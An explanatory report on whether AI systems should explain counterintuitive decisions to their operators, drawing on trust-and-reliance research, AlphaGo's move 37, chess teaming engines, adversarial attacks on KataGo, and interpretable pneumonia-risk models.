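# Whether AI systems should have to explain counterintuitive decisions to their operators: effects on trust and performance

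## The demand for explanations and how trust is measured

Many AI systems recommend a decision and leave a person to accept or reject it, and sometimes the person would have decided differently. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars to judge whether the asking price in a listing was reasonable or too high, and put an AI system's verdict next to each listing. A participant might study the photographs and the mileage and think the price reasonable, while the system's verdict is "overpriced". The participant then has to decide which judgment is wrong.

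Asking the system for its reasons seems natural because they can reveal a detail the participant overlooked or show that the system misread the listing, which helps the participant decide whether to follow its advice. But reasons might also make the advice more convincing whether or not it is right, or make good advice look dubious. So it is an open question whether requiring AI systems to explain counterintuitive decisions makes people's trust in them more accurate and improves the results.

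In this report, the operator is the person who supervises a system and can accept, change or reject what it proposes. A counterintuitive decision is one that conflicts with what a competent operator would have chosen. It may be better than the operator's choice or a mistake. An explanation is information about why the system chose as it did.

### Explaining a choice and restricting it

People who want AI decisions to be understandable may want the system to choose whatever it rates best and then explain the choice, or they may want to limit it to choices that people can recognise as reasonable. Such a limit would have prevented the Go program AlphaGo from playing move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, a strong move that experts would not have chosen. It would also have excluded one hospital model's false rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

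A duty to explain does not directly forbid any choice, but it may narrow the system's choices indirectly. Developers may settle for a simpler system that they know how to explain, and operators may veto choices when the explanation doesn't convince them. The size of these effects depends on how developers and operators respond to the duty. A recognisability rule, by contrast, forbids odd choices outright. In its strictest form, it requires full conformance, meaning that the system's choice must match what the operator would have done.

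In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 physicians about medical expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to a patient's case and advise the doctor. The physicians rated fifteen possible requirements from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions ranked first, at 1.42, while simulating physicians' thought processes ranked seventh, at 0.64. Never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked fourteenth, at −0.45, so the physicians were evidently willing to tolerate errors. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave its advice dogmatically, even if it was accurate.

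The survey is good evidence of what doctors wanted, but it measured only attitudes and did not test whether explanations led to better diagnoses, so it is weak evidence of what would help them. It was also limited to one area around Stanford, and 85 of the respondents had signed up for a course on medical computing. Teach and Shortliffe recommend that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", which is worrying because a persuasive justification could lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis.

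How far an explanation can mislead depends partly on where it comes from. An interpretable model, such as a risk score that adds a few points for age and a few for blood pressure, is simple enough that a person can follow how its inputs produce its output, so the model is its own explanation. A large neural network is too complex to follow this way, so developers add a separate procedure that generates an after-the-fact explanation of its decisions. Such an explanation is faithful if it describes what actually drove the decision and plausible if it sounds right to a person. It can easily be plausible without being faithful, and a faithful explanation of a strange decision may sound absurd.

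### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on research about trust between people and trust in machines, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how often the operator acts on the system's advice. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or distrust a system but have to use it.

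Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability, so that the operator accepts good advice and rejects bad advice. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is therefore to "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." They also raise the possibility, as a topic for research, that simpler, less capable automation may sometimes give better results than a more capable system that operators cannot understand.

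An operator's trust should match a system's capability in each case as well as on average. Lee and See use the word resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator who knows that a system is right four times in five, and trusts it to that degree in every case, has no way to tell which decisions are wrong. Explanations of individual decisions should help with this. They are needed most when a decision is counterintuitive, because a discrepancy between what operators expect and what the automation does can undermine trust even when the automation performs well, as Lee and See report.

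Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. One source of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid algorithms even when they outperform people. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithmic forecaster more quickly than in a human one after seeing both make the same mistake. Automation bias is a source of over-reliance, in which people defer to a system because they believe it is superior, and stop checking it.

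Asking operators how much they trust a system is cheap, but the answers are a poor guide to any of this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Twenty of the papers also collected ratings such as confidence, usefulness or trust. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not necessarily reveal whether reliance was appropriate; people can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. (Twenty of the 22 papers tested novices, so even the behavioural results may not carry over to professional operators.)

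The accuracy of the final decisions is a better measure, but it can also mislead. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that a change to a system that is usually right can raise accuracy solely by making people accept more of its advice, even if they get no better at spotting its errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws the same distinction formally, between how often people follow the recommendation and how well they tell one situation from another. Researchers have to count acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice separately to see which of the two an explanation has changed.

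### A model of disagreements

The simplest setting is a yes/no decision, where exactly one of the operator and the system is right if they disagree. Cases of agreement are excluded because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, when the operator's initial decision matches the advice, what the operator does next doesn't show whether they relied on it.

Let q be the share of disagreements in which the system is right. Let a be the share of its right advice that the operator accepts, and b the share of its wrong advice that the operator accepts. Then, over all disagreements,

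share decided correctly = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)

The term qa is the share of cases in which the operator accepts correct advice. The term (1 − q)(1 − b) is the share in which the operator rejects wrong advice and keeps their own correct judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues split final accuracy the same way, into correct adherence and correct overrides. Under-reliance is the rate at which the operator rejects correct advice, 1 − a, and over-reliance is the rate at which they accept wrong advice, b.

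In 100 disagreements with q = 0.8, the system is right in 80 and wrong in 20. An operator who cannot tell these apart and accepts half of the advice gets 40 + 10 = 50 right. If an explanation only persuades, and the operator accepts 90% of all advice, the total rises to 72 + 2 = 74. If it helps the operator separate good advice from bad, so that they accept 90% of the good and 30% of the bad (a = 0.9, b = 0.3), the total is 72 + 14 = 86. If it makes the operator suspicious of all advice (a = b = 0.3), the total is 24 + 14 = 38. The table also shows results for the same operators with a worse system, for which q = 0.4.

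| Operator's response | a | b | Correct if q = 0.8 | Correct if q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts half of everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Persuaded | 0.9 | 0.9 | 74% | 42% |
| Separates good from bad | 0.9 | 0.3 | 86% | 78% |
| Suspicious | 0.3 | 0.3 | 38% | 54% |
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 80% | 40% |

At q = 0.8, persuasion produces a gain of 24 points, but the persuaded operator still does worse than one who accepts everything without looking and scores 80%. To beat that score, an operator must reject more cases of wrong advice than of right advice. In 100 cases, an operator with a = 0.9 rejects 8 pieces of right advice, and so must reject more than 8 of the 20 wrong ones, which requires b to be below 0.6.

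With q = 0.4 the same persuasion lowers the result from 50% to 42%. The turning point is easy to derive. If an explanation only persuades, a and b are equal; call their common value p. The formula becomes

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1)

Raising p therefore helps only if 2q − 1 is positive, which means q must exceed one half. If q is exactly one half, raising p has no effect.

The value q is the share of disagreements in which the system is right, not its overall accuracy. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions the operator and system agree on 900, with 850 of those correct, and disagree on the other 100. If q is 0.4, the system is right in 890 cases and the unaided operator in 910. Operators should therefore not let themselves be persuaded to follow this system when they disagree with it, even though it is 89% accurate. In general, q is above ½ exactly when the system is more accurate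 than the operator working alone, because the cases where they agree add equally to both scores. The value of q can also vary by type of case, since a system could be right in most disagreements over routine cases but wrong in most over rare ones.

The formula also measures how the recognisability rule affects accuracy. Under full conformance the system always follows the operator's choice, so the operator's judgement decides every case where the two would have disagreed. The share of those cases decided correctly is 1 − q, which is 20% with the good system and 60% with the bad one.

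The model is crude. It gives every error the same weight, although a missed cancer is worse than a needless scan, and it leaves out the time operators spend reading explanations. It also treats q as fixed, but a developer who switches to a simpler AI system because it is easier to explain may change q.

Measuring a and b takes some care. In most of the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people first decided alone, then saw the advice and could revise. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the cases where the first decision conflicted with the advice, and computes acceptance separately for right and wrong advice. Where people saw the advice from the outset, it uses a control group without AI to estimate how often they would likely have disagreed. Schoeffer and colleagues criticize the two-step design because real work often includes no independent first decision, and because people may cling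 to an answer they have already given.

Participants in the used-car experiment made no first decision either, so the formula applies to all the listings, and q is the system's accuracy, which Mishra and colleagues fixed at 75% by their choice of listings. The plainest of the four displays showed only the overall verdict. The fullest also showed separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical data, each with a written explanation. Participants who saw the fullest display accepted right advice more often than those who saw the plainest (77.4% against 67.8%), a statistically clear difference. They rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%), but the rates for wrong advice did not differ detectably across the four displays. With these figures, the formula gives 61.8% correct for the plainest display and 66.9% for the fullest, which are the accuracies that Mishra and colleagues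 report.

The fuller display raised accuracy by five points, mostly because participants became more willing to agree with the system, but an evaluation that measured only accuracy would miss this cause. The gap between acceptance of right and of wrong advice, a − b, barely changed, rising from 11.6 points to 12.8. If the system had been right only 40% of the time, the same two shifts would have lowered accuracy by about one point. Even with the fullest display, participants scored well below the 75% they would have achieved by accepting every verdict.

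## Go and chess: strong moves that experts would not have chosen

Board games offer unusually clear examples of counterintuitive decisions because every game ends in an undisputed result. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

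### Move 37

AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how its developers first trained one of the networks to predict human experts' moves, then improved it through games the program played against itself. AlphaGo could therefore also estimate how likely a human was to play a given move. According to Google, it estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its move 37 in the second game.

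Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo in 2015, told Google Arts & Culture that the move "goes against all conventional teaching". He added that no experienced human player would ever have made it. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that several of AlphaGo's moves in that game surprised the expert commentators, and one expert praised the "great beauty" of the opening. All of this comes from the company that owns AlphaGo, which is a reason to discount the enthusiasm somewhat. AlphaGo won the game, but one win can't show how much a single move contributed.

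The 1 in 10,000 estimate for move 37 measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same estimate, and it led to his only win. A rule against moves with less than, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from a human would have forbidden both, along with many blunders, since most moves that experts never play are bad. A commentator watching move 37 therefore had good reason to suspect a mistake. The main evidence against a mistake was AlphaGo's record, which by then included wins over Fan Hui and a win over Lee in the first game.

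An explanation might not have helped much. AlphaGo's search favoured the move because the continuations it examined led to positions that the program rated highly. That explanation accurately describes how AlphaGo chose the move, but it gives a commentator nothing to check on the board. An explanation in terms Go players use, such as influence over the centre, would be easier to follow, but if a human expert had supplied it afterwards, it might not have matched how AlphaGo chose the move.

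### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind stopped training on human games. Its new program, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules and random play. Its neural network takes in the board and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. A search guided by the network then tries 1,600 continuations per move and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's results and its estimate closer to the actual winner. The improved network then guides the next searches. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

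To find out what human examples contribute, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate human players. In positions from professional games, its first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. The self-play program was nonetheless the stronger player, and was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

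This result is easy to overstate. The human-trained network learned from amateur games, so its weakness doesn't show how well a perfect imitator of professionals would play. The difference in agreement was also only about five percentage points. A larger self-play network that Silver and colleagues trained for 40 days was much stronger, yet it agreed with professionals slightly more often (51.3%). AlphaGo Zero also learned some ordinary Go, including several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, though it later came to prefer previously unknown variants.

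Commentary at the time stressed the break with human knowledge. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, whom Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes, wrote that systems based on reinforcement learning, which is learning from the results of one's own actions, can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. Nautilus described dependence on human knowledge as a primary limit on how smart machines can become. Silver and colleagues put it more cautiously, writing that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it. Their own ratings of successive versions support the caution:

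| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui, 2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017) | Yes, at the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | 5,185 |

On the Elo scale of playing strength, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. The largest jump, 1,119 points, is between two programs that both began with human games. AlphaGo Zero is 327 points above AlphaGo Master, but this gain can't all be attributed to removing human games, because AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed inputs that AlphaGo Zero did not. Programs that start from human examples, such as the one that played Move 37, can evidently go far beyond those examples if they are then free to improve.

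*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Superhuman play has since become routine. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) observe in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* that chess commentators now call out "engine moves" that only a computer would play. Players who copy an engine's recommendation often don't know how to continue.

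### What a restriction costs

AlphaGo Zero's success suggests a general argument against requiring AI decisions to look reasonable to people. Call a complete rule for choosing a move in every position a policy. Let Π be the set of all policies, and H the smaller set of policies whose every choice a competent person would recognise as reasonable. Let V(π) be the average result of policy π. Then

max V(π) over π in H ≤ max V(π) over π in Π

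The inequality holds because every policy in H is also in Π. Restricting the choice to H makes the best achievable result worse only if H contains no optimal policy.

If an odd move gives a 65% chance of winning and the best recognisable alternative gives 60%, forbidding the odd move lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points. If some recognisable move also gives 65%, forbidding the odd one doesn't lower the chance, however brilliant it looks. Nobody has proved that every conventional alternative to Move 37 was worse, so forbidding it might not have lowered AlphaGo's chance of winning.

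The defeats of human champions also don't measure how much performance is lost by restricting a system to H. H contains policies far better than any living player's, such as one that plays only conventional moves but calculates their consequences without error. The inequality doesn't determine whether the gap between that policy and the best unrestricted one is large or small.

The inequality also compares the best policy in each set, but developers get whichever policy their training finds. A restriction can help a weak learner by steering it away from bad options. Early in training, the program that imitated humans was stronger than the self-play program, which overtook it only with more practice. The original AlphaGo also used its move-predicting network to narrow the search to promising moves. A system with little experience of its task may well do better by sticking to what experts would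 recognise.

A system that explains its decisions only afterwards is still free to pick anything in Π, so none of this counts directly against after-the-fact explanation. The inequality applies only where a duty to explain narrows the choice indirectly, because operators veto moves or a developer switches to a simpler model (which may reduce accuracy little or not at all). If operators must approve the explanation before a move goes ahead, the system can in effect make only the decisions it can justify to them.

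How many correct decisions an approval rule excludes depends on what the explanation has to achieve. Hamade and colleagues note that a good chess move may have no succinct explanation. Their theoretical reason is that computer scientists believe evaluating positions in such games, generalised to boards of any size, lies outside NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. Requiring a full, checkable justification for operators would therefore rule out some correct decisions, while requiring only useful information, such as the reply the engine predicts or the threat the move counters, would not.

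### Teaching people the strange moves

The set H can grow when people learn the idea behind a strange strategy and recognise it as reasonable. The same rule then excludes fewer strategies.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether top players could learn concepts that AlphaZero used and humans did not. They searched the program's internal activity for candidate concepts and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that human games did not contain. They then gave four grandmasters 36 to 48 puzzles each, in three phases. The grandmasters first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points between the first phase and the last.

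All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. If the puzzles were spread evenly over the phases, each phase had 12 to 16, and a gain of 6 percentage points is about one more puzzle solved. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who skipped the lesson, so it is also hard to separate the effect of the concepts from ordinary practice or an easier final set. In the *PNAS* version of the study, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call it preliminary and a proof of concept. The participants were all current or former world champions, so their results may not apply to ordinary players. Schut and colleagues also discarded candidate concepts that another network couldn't learn, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught.

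The grandmasters learned from worked examples that they had time to study. An operator who has to accept or reject a recommendation within a minute would find it much harder to absorb a new idea. This suggests doing some of the explaining in training, where operators could study the system's past odd choices, both those that turned out well and those that turned out badly.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides much broader evidence that Go experts change their play once superhuman programs exist. The study covers more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of each decision, comparing the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the program's choice. Professionals made better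 decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those new moves became more closely associated with good decisions. This fits Fan Hui's remark that AlphaGo's style freed human players from tradition.

Shin and colleagues observed a historical change rather than running an experiment, so other changes in professional Go over the same years may have contributed. Their measure is also somewhat circular, because a player who memorises moves recommended by one strong program will tend to score well when another strong program is used to evaluate them. Still, since these programs beat every human, their evaluations are probably the best standard available. If tournament organisers had banned unrecognisable moves in 2016, professionals would have had fewer new ideas to learn from.

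### Moves that a weaker partner can follow up

In the examples so far, the system kept playing on its own after each odd move. In many jobs a person has to take over, and a brilliant decision is of little use if that person mishandles what comes next. Hamade and colleagues studied this problem with teams of chess engines. Their strong engine was a small version of Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. The weak partners were versions of Maia, an engine that imitates human players of a chosen level. In most tests, those were players at about the 20th percentile on a popular chess website.

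In the first format, each side consisted of a strong engine and a weak one. Before every move, a coin toss decided which engine would play, and the two couldn't consult each other. Hamade and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that may hand control to its driver at any moment. In the second format, called hand and brain, the strong engine named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one chose a move with a piece of that type.

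Hamade and colleagues built three engines for these teams. One searched ahead using only Maia's judgement, so it followed the moves a weak player would make. Another calculated two moves ahead, averaging over who might get to play. The third was Leela retrained on team games. All three did better than Leela when each side had a Maia partner. The two-move calculator scored 66.5% in the coin-toss format, counting a draw as half a win, and the Maia-based search scored about 60% in hand and brain. In ordinary chess against Leela, the same two engines scored only 14% and 0.5%.

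A weaker engine could win because its partner played better than the stronger engine's partner. In the coin-toss games, the two-move calculator gave away an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance per move, 0.21 more than Leela. But its weak partner gave away 3.37 points per move, 0.84 fewer than Leela's partner.

Part of the gain came from laying traps for the weak player on the other side, rather than from making moves that partners could follow. In the coin-toss games, the retrained version of Leela showed no immediate helping effect on its partner. In hand and brain, the most successful engine led its partner to choose slightly worse moves but made up for it by causing more errors on the opposing team. An operator rarely has a weak opponent to trick, so followable decisions could help less in a hospital or a control room than these scores suggest.

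The engines' success also depended on how accurately they modeled their partners. With models of 23 individual human players as partners, a version of the calculator built around a generic Maia still beat Leela, but its median score fell to 53.3%. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a partner of similar strength but a very different style, engines designed for Maia lost. No people took part in any of the games, but there is at least one human parallel. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that as the brain he often picks inferior moves that suit a weaker hand.

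These results don't contradict the inequality, because they change what V measures. If V is the team's result, the best policy takes account of the partner's mistakes and may well consist of moves the partner would recognise. A limit on strange decisions then lowers V less, and a good designer might even choose one. Hamade and colleagues propose calling an action interpretable if a weaker player can follow it up effectively. To the extent that their engines met that standard, they did so without giving their partners any explanation.

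### When a superhuman program blunders

Accepting every move a program plays because it has a strong winning record is risky, as research on KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, shows. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. Its most successful strategy was to capture groups of stones that form a closed loop, because KataGo misjudged the danger to them. The strategy worked even when KataGo's search made up to ten million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without computer help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

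KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that an updated attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers added more examples in February 2024, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, with KataGo's search set to 65,536 visits per move. The success rate was lower than against the undefended program, so the extra training had made the attack harder, but the weakness remained in positions that the paper describes as easy for a human to handle correctly.

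KataGo won mostly in positions that arise in ordinary play, and the attackers steered it into other positions. A superhuman program's q, the share of disagreements in which the system is right, can be close to 1 in normal games and close to 0 when a looped group is in danger. An operator who accepts every odd move because of the program's overall record will lose games in which a looped group is in danger, while one who insists on conventional moves will give up much of the program's strength in normal games.

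An explanation could help the operator tell the two situations apart, but only if it contains the right information. The program's estimated chance of winning would not help, because it is based on the same mistaken assessment of the position. A display of which groups the program classifies as safe would be more useful, because a human player could see that a group marked as safe was about to be captured. This display would have helped less with move 37, where the difficulty for a human expert was seeing what the move would achieve much later in the game.

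## Hospital models: a wrong asthma rule caught, biased diagnoses missed

A model that advises doctors on whether to admit a patient has to learn from records of past patients. Those records show how each patient fared under the treatment they received, but not how they would have fared under another, so the model can learn something false. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which this happened.

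### How the asthma rule arose

The project compared several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is safer for them and cheaper. One method produced if-then rules that anyone could read. According to one rule, patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

Doctors believe the opposite, that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care. The care was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The learning method matched patients' conditions to their outcomes without accounting for the extra care, so it attributed the effect of the care to the asthma, an error statisticians call confounding.

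Some invented numbers show why the rule is dangerous. Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if doctors treated them at home, but only 6% die in intensive care, where nearly all of them go. Suppose also that 11% of other patients die with the care they usually get. A model that learns from the records will then estimate

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 6%

while the doctor who is deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know

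P(death | asthma, treatment at home) = 20%

The first figure is accurate for past patients. But if a hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%, it will send home the asthmatic patients, and their risk will rise from 6% to 20%.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't catch this mistake. Developers usually test a model on patients whose records they held back during training, and those patients received the same kind of care. A model that rates asthmatic patients as low-risk predicts their deaths better than one that rates them as high-risk, so the false rule raises the model's score.

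### Why the project rejected its neural networks

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one pneumonia dataset, the neural network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up a weighted score. On a second dataset, it led by only about 0.02. The project's researchers still judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

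The asthma rule was the reason, although nobody had found it in the neural networks. Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks learned the same pattern because they trained on the same kind of records. This is plausible, since logistic regression had learned it too. In that model, asthma had a single negative weight, which the researchers could see and change to zero or a positive number. A neural network spreads the influence of asthma over many weights, and that influence can vary with the patient's other conditions, so the rule can't be seen in any single number.

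The researchers knew several ways to repair a network that had learned the asthma rule, such as removing asthma from its inputs. They could also have tested for the rule by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in many patients' records and checking whether the predicted risk fell. But they would have had to suspect asthma first, and they worried about errors that nobody suspected. For example, Caruana and colleagues write that if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home.

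Interpretability let people find the false rule and remove it before the model affected anyone's treatment, but it did not make the model any less likely to learn the rule. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) likewise says that a hypothetical model with an AUC of 0.95 is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

### A model that doctors can read and edit

Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a newer type of interpretable model, the GA2M. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and lists 46 facts about each, from age to X-ray findings. If p is a patient's predicted probability of death, the model has the form

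log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the points for one fact about the patient, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid that gives the points for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, and one more point raises that to about 23%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. The points add up exactly to the prediction, so showing them explains it faithfully.

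The pneumonia model had 56 such terms, few enough for an expert to review them all. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues point out that an expert could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and they suspect the same cause, since these patients may receive earlier and more aggressive care.

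The curve for heart rate had no information between 40 and 120, which revealed that the records listed all rates in that range as zero, a code for "normal". A doctor looking at a single prediction would have been unlikely to notice this.

### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

If an interpretable model can be as accurate as an opaque one, requiring interpretable models has little downside. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models for such decisions from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterward. She warns that the practice of explaining opaque models could "potentially cause catastrophic harm to society", and names criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision as fields where interpretable models could replace them.

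Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on the pneumonia data and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data for the second task covered about 196,000 patients, with 3,956 variables for each. The GAM in the table is a GA2M without the terms for pairs of variables. Random forests and LogitBoost combine so many small models that people cannot follow the result.

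| Method | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable GA2M scored highest on pneumonia. On readmission it was practically level with LogitBoost, the best method, while logistic regression was 0.03 behind. These results support Rudin's proposal for data of this kind, in which each input has a meaning of its own. They also suggest that how much performance developers lose by using an interpretable model depends heavily on which one they choose.

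But Caruana and colleagues also write in the same paper that readable models, such as logistic regression and single decision trees, are often significantly less accurate. The largest gap they report, 0.86 against 0.77 in the 1990s, would mean that the neural network correctly ranked nine more of every hundred pairs of patients. A GA2M might have closed that gap, but they report no GA2M result for that dataset. Their table also includes no neural network, and since they had helped invent GA2M, they had reason to choose tasks that suited it.

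Neither task involved raw images. A doctor can easily check a curve that shows how risk depends on age, but can't interpret one that shows how it depends on the brightness of a single pixel in an X-ray. Success with tables of patient facts is therefore weak evidence that a readable model could match an opaque one at reading X-rays.

Larger models are also harder to read. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest for each of three patients. An expert could look up any term, but a false rule could easily stay hidden among the thousands that nobody had looked at. The model that nearly tied with LogitBoost on readmission was therefore much harder to check than the pneumonia model.

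In the pneumonia study, medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges, such as 40–54 and 55–63 for age. When Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on these ranges instead of the exact values, it predicted slightly less well, with its AUC falling by about 0.01. Logistic regression had used the experts' ranges too, so some of its deficit may have come from the ranges rather than from its simple form.

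### Surprising patterns that may be true

An expert who can edit a model can also damage it by removing a pattern that is surprising but true. The pneumonia model shows a small jump in risk at age 67 and another at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first may reflect retirement, which could change people's activity and health insurance. The second could come from doctors treating patients over 85 differently or from chance variation in the data. They say they can't yet tell which details of their curves are real.

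Accuracy on past records can't show whether an edit to the model was right. Deleting the asthma term makes the model safer to use but less accurate on those records, and deleting a true pattern would also make it less accurate. Retraining on a different sample of patients, which Caruana and colleagues suggest for the jump at age 86, would help detect patterns that arose by chance. It would not help with confounding, because the asthma pattern would appear again wherever hospitals gave asthmatic patients extra care.

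Removing the asthma rule was justified because the way hospitals treated asthma patients explained the pattern without supposing that asthma protects anyone. Surprise alone would have been a poor reason to remove it. Caruana and colleagues therefore recommend investigating the patterns for lung disease and chest pain before changing them. An editor who skips that investigation makes the model conform to expert opinion, and the hospital loses anything the model had learned that experts didn't know.

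### Heatmaps for biased diagnoses

The pneumonia researchers examined a model before anyone used it, but most proposals for explanation are meant to help a clinician who sees a prediction about one patient. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased.

In an online experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and saw their test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard AI model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers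 had deliberately biased.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanation: a heatmap marking the areas of the X-ray that the model based its prediction on. For the biased models, these areas were unrelated to the disease. A heatmap might, for example, highlight signs of low bone density, which is common in old age.

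Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table shows how much the AI's predictions changed that accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions from | Without explanation (231 clinicians) | With heatmap (226 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

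The biased predictions did much more harm than the standard ones did good, and the heatmaps reduced that harm by only 2.3 points. The reduction was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps could have slightly increased the harm or undone more than half of it, but not all of it.

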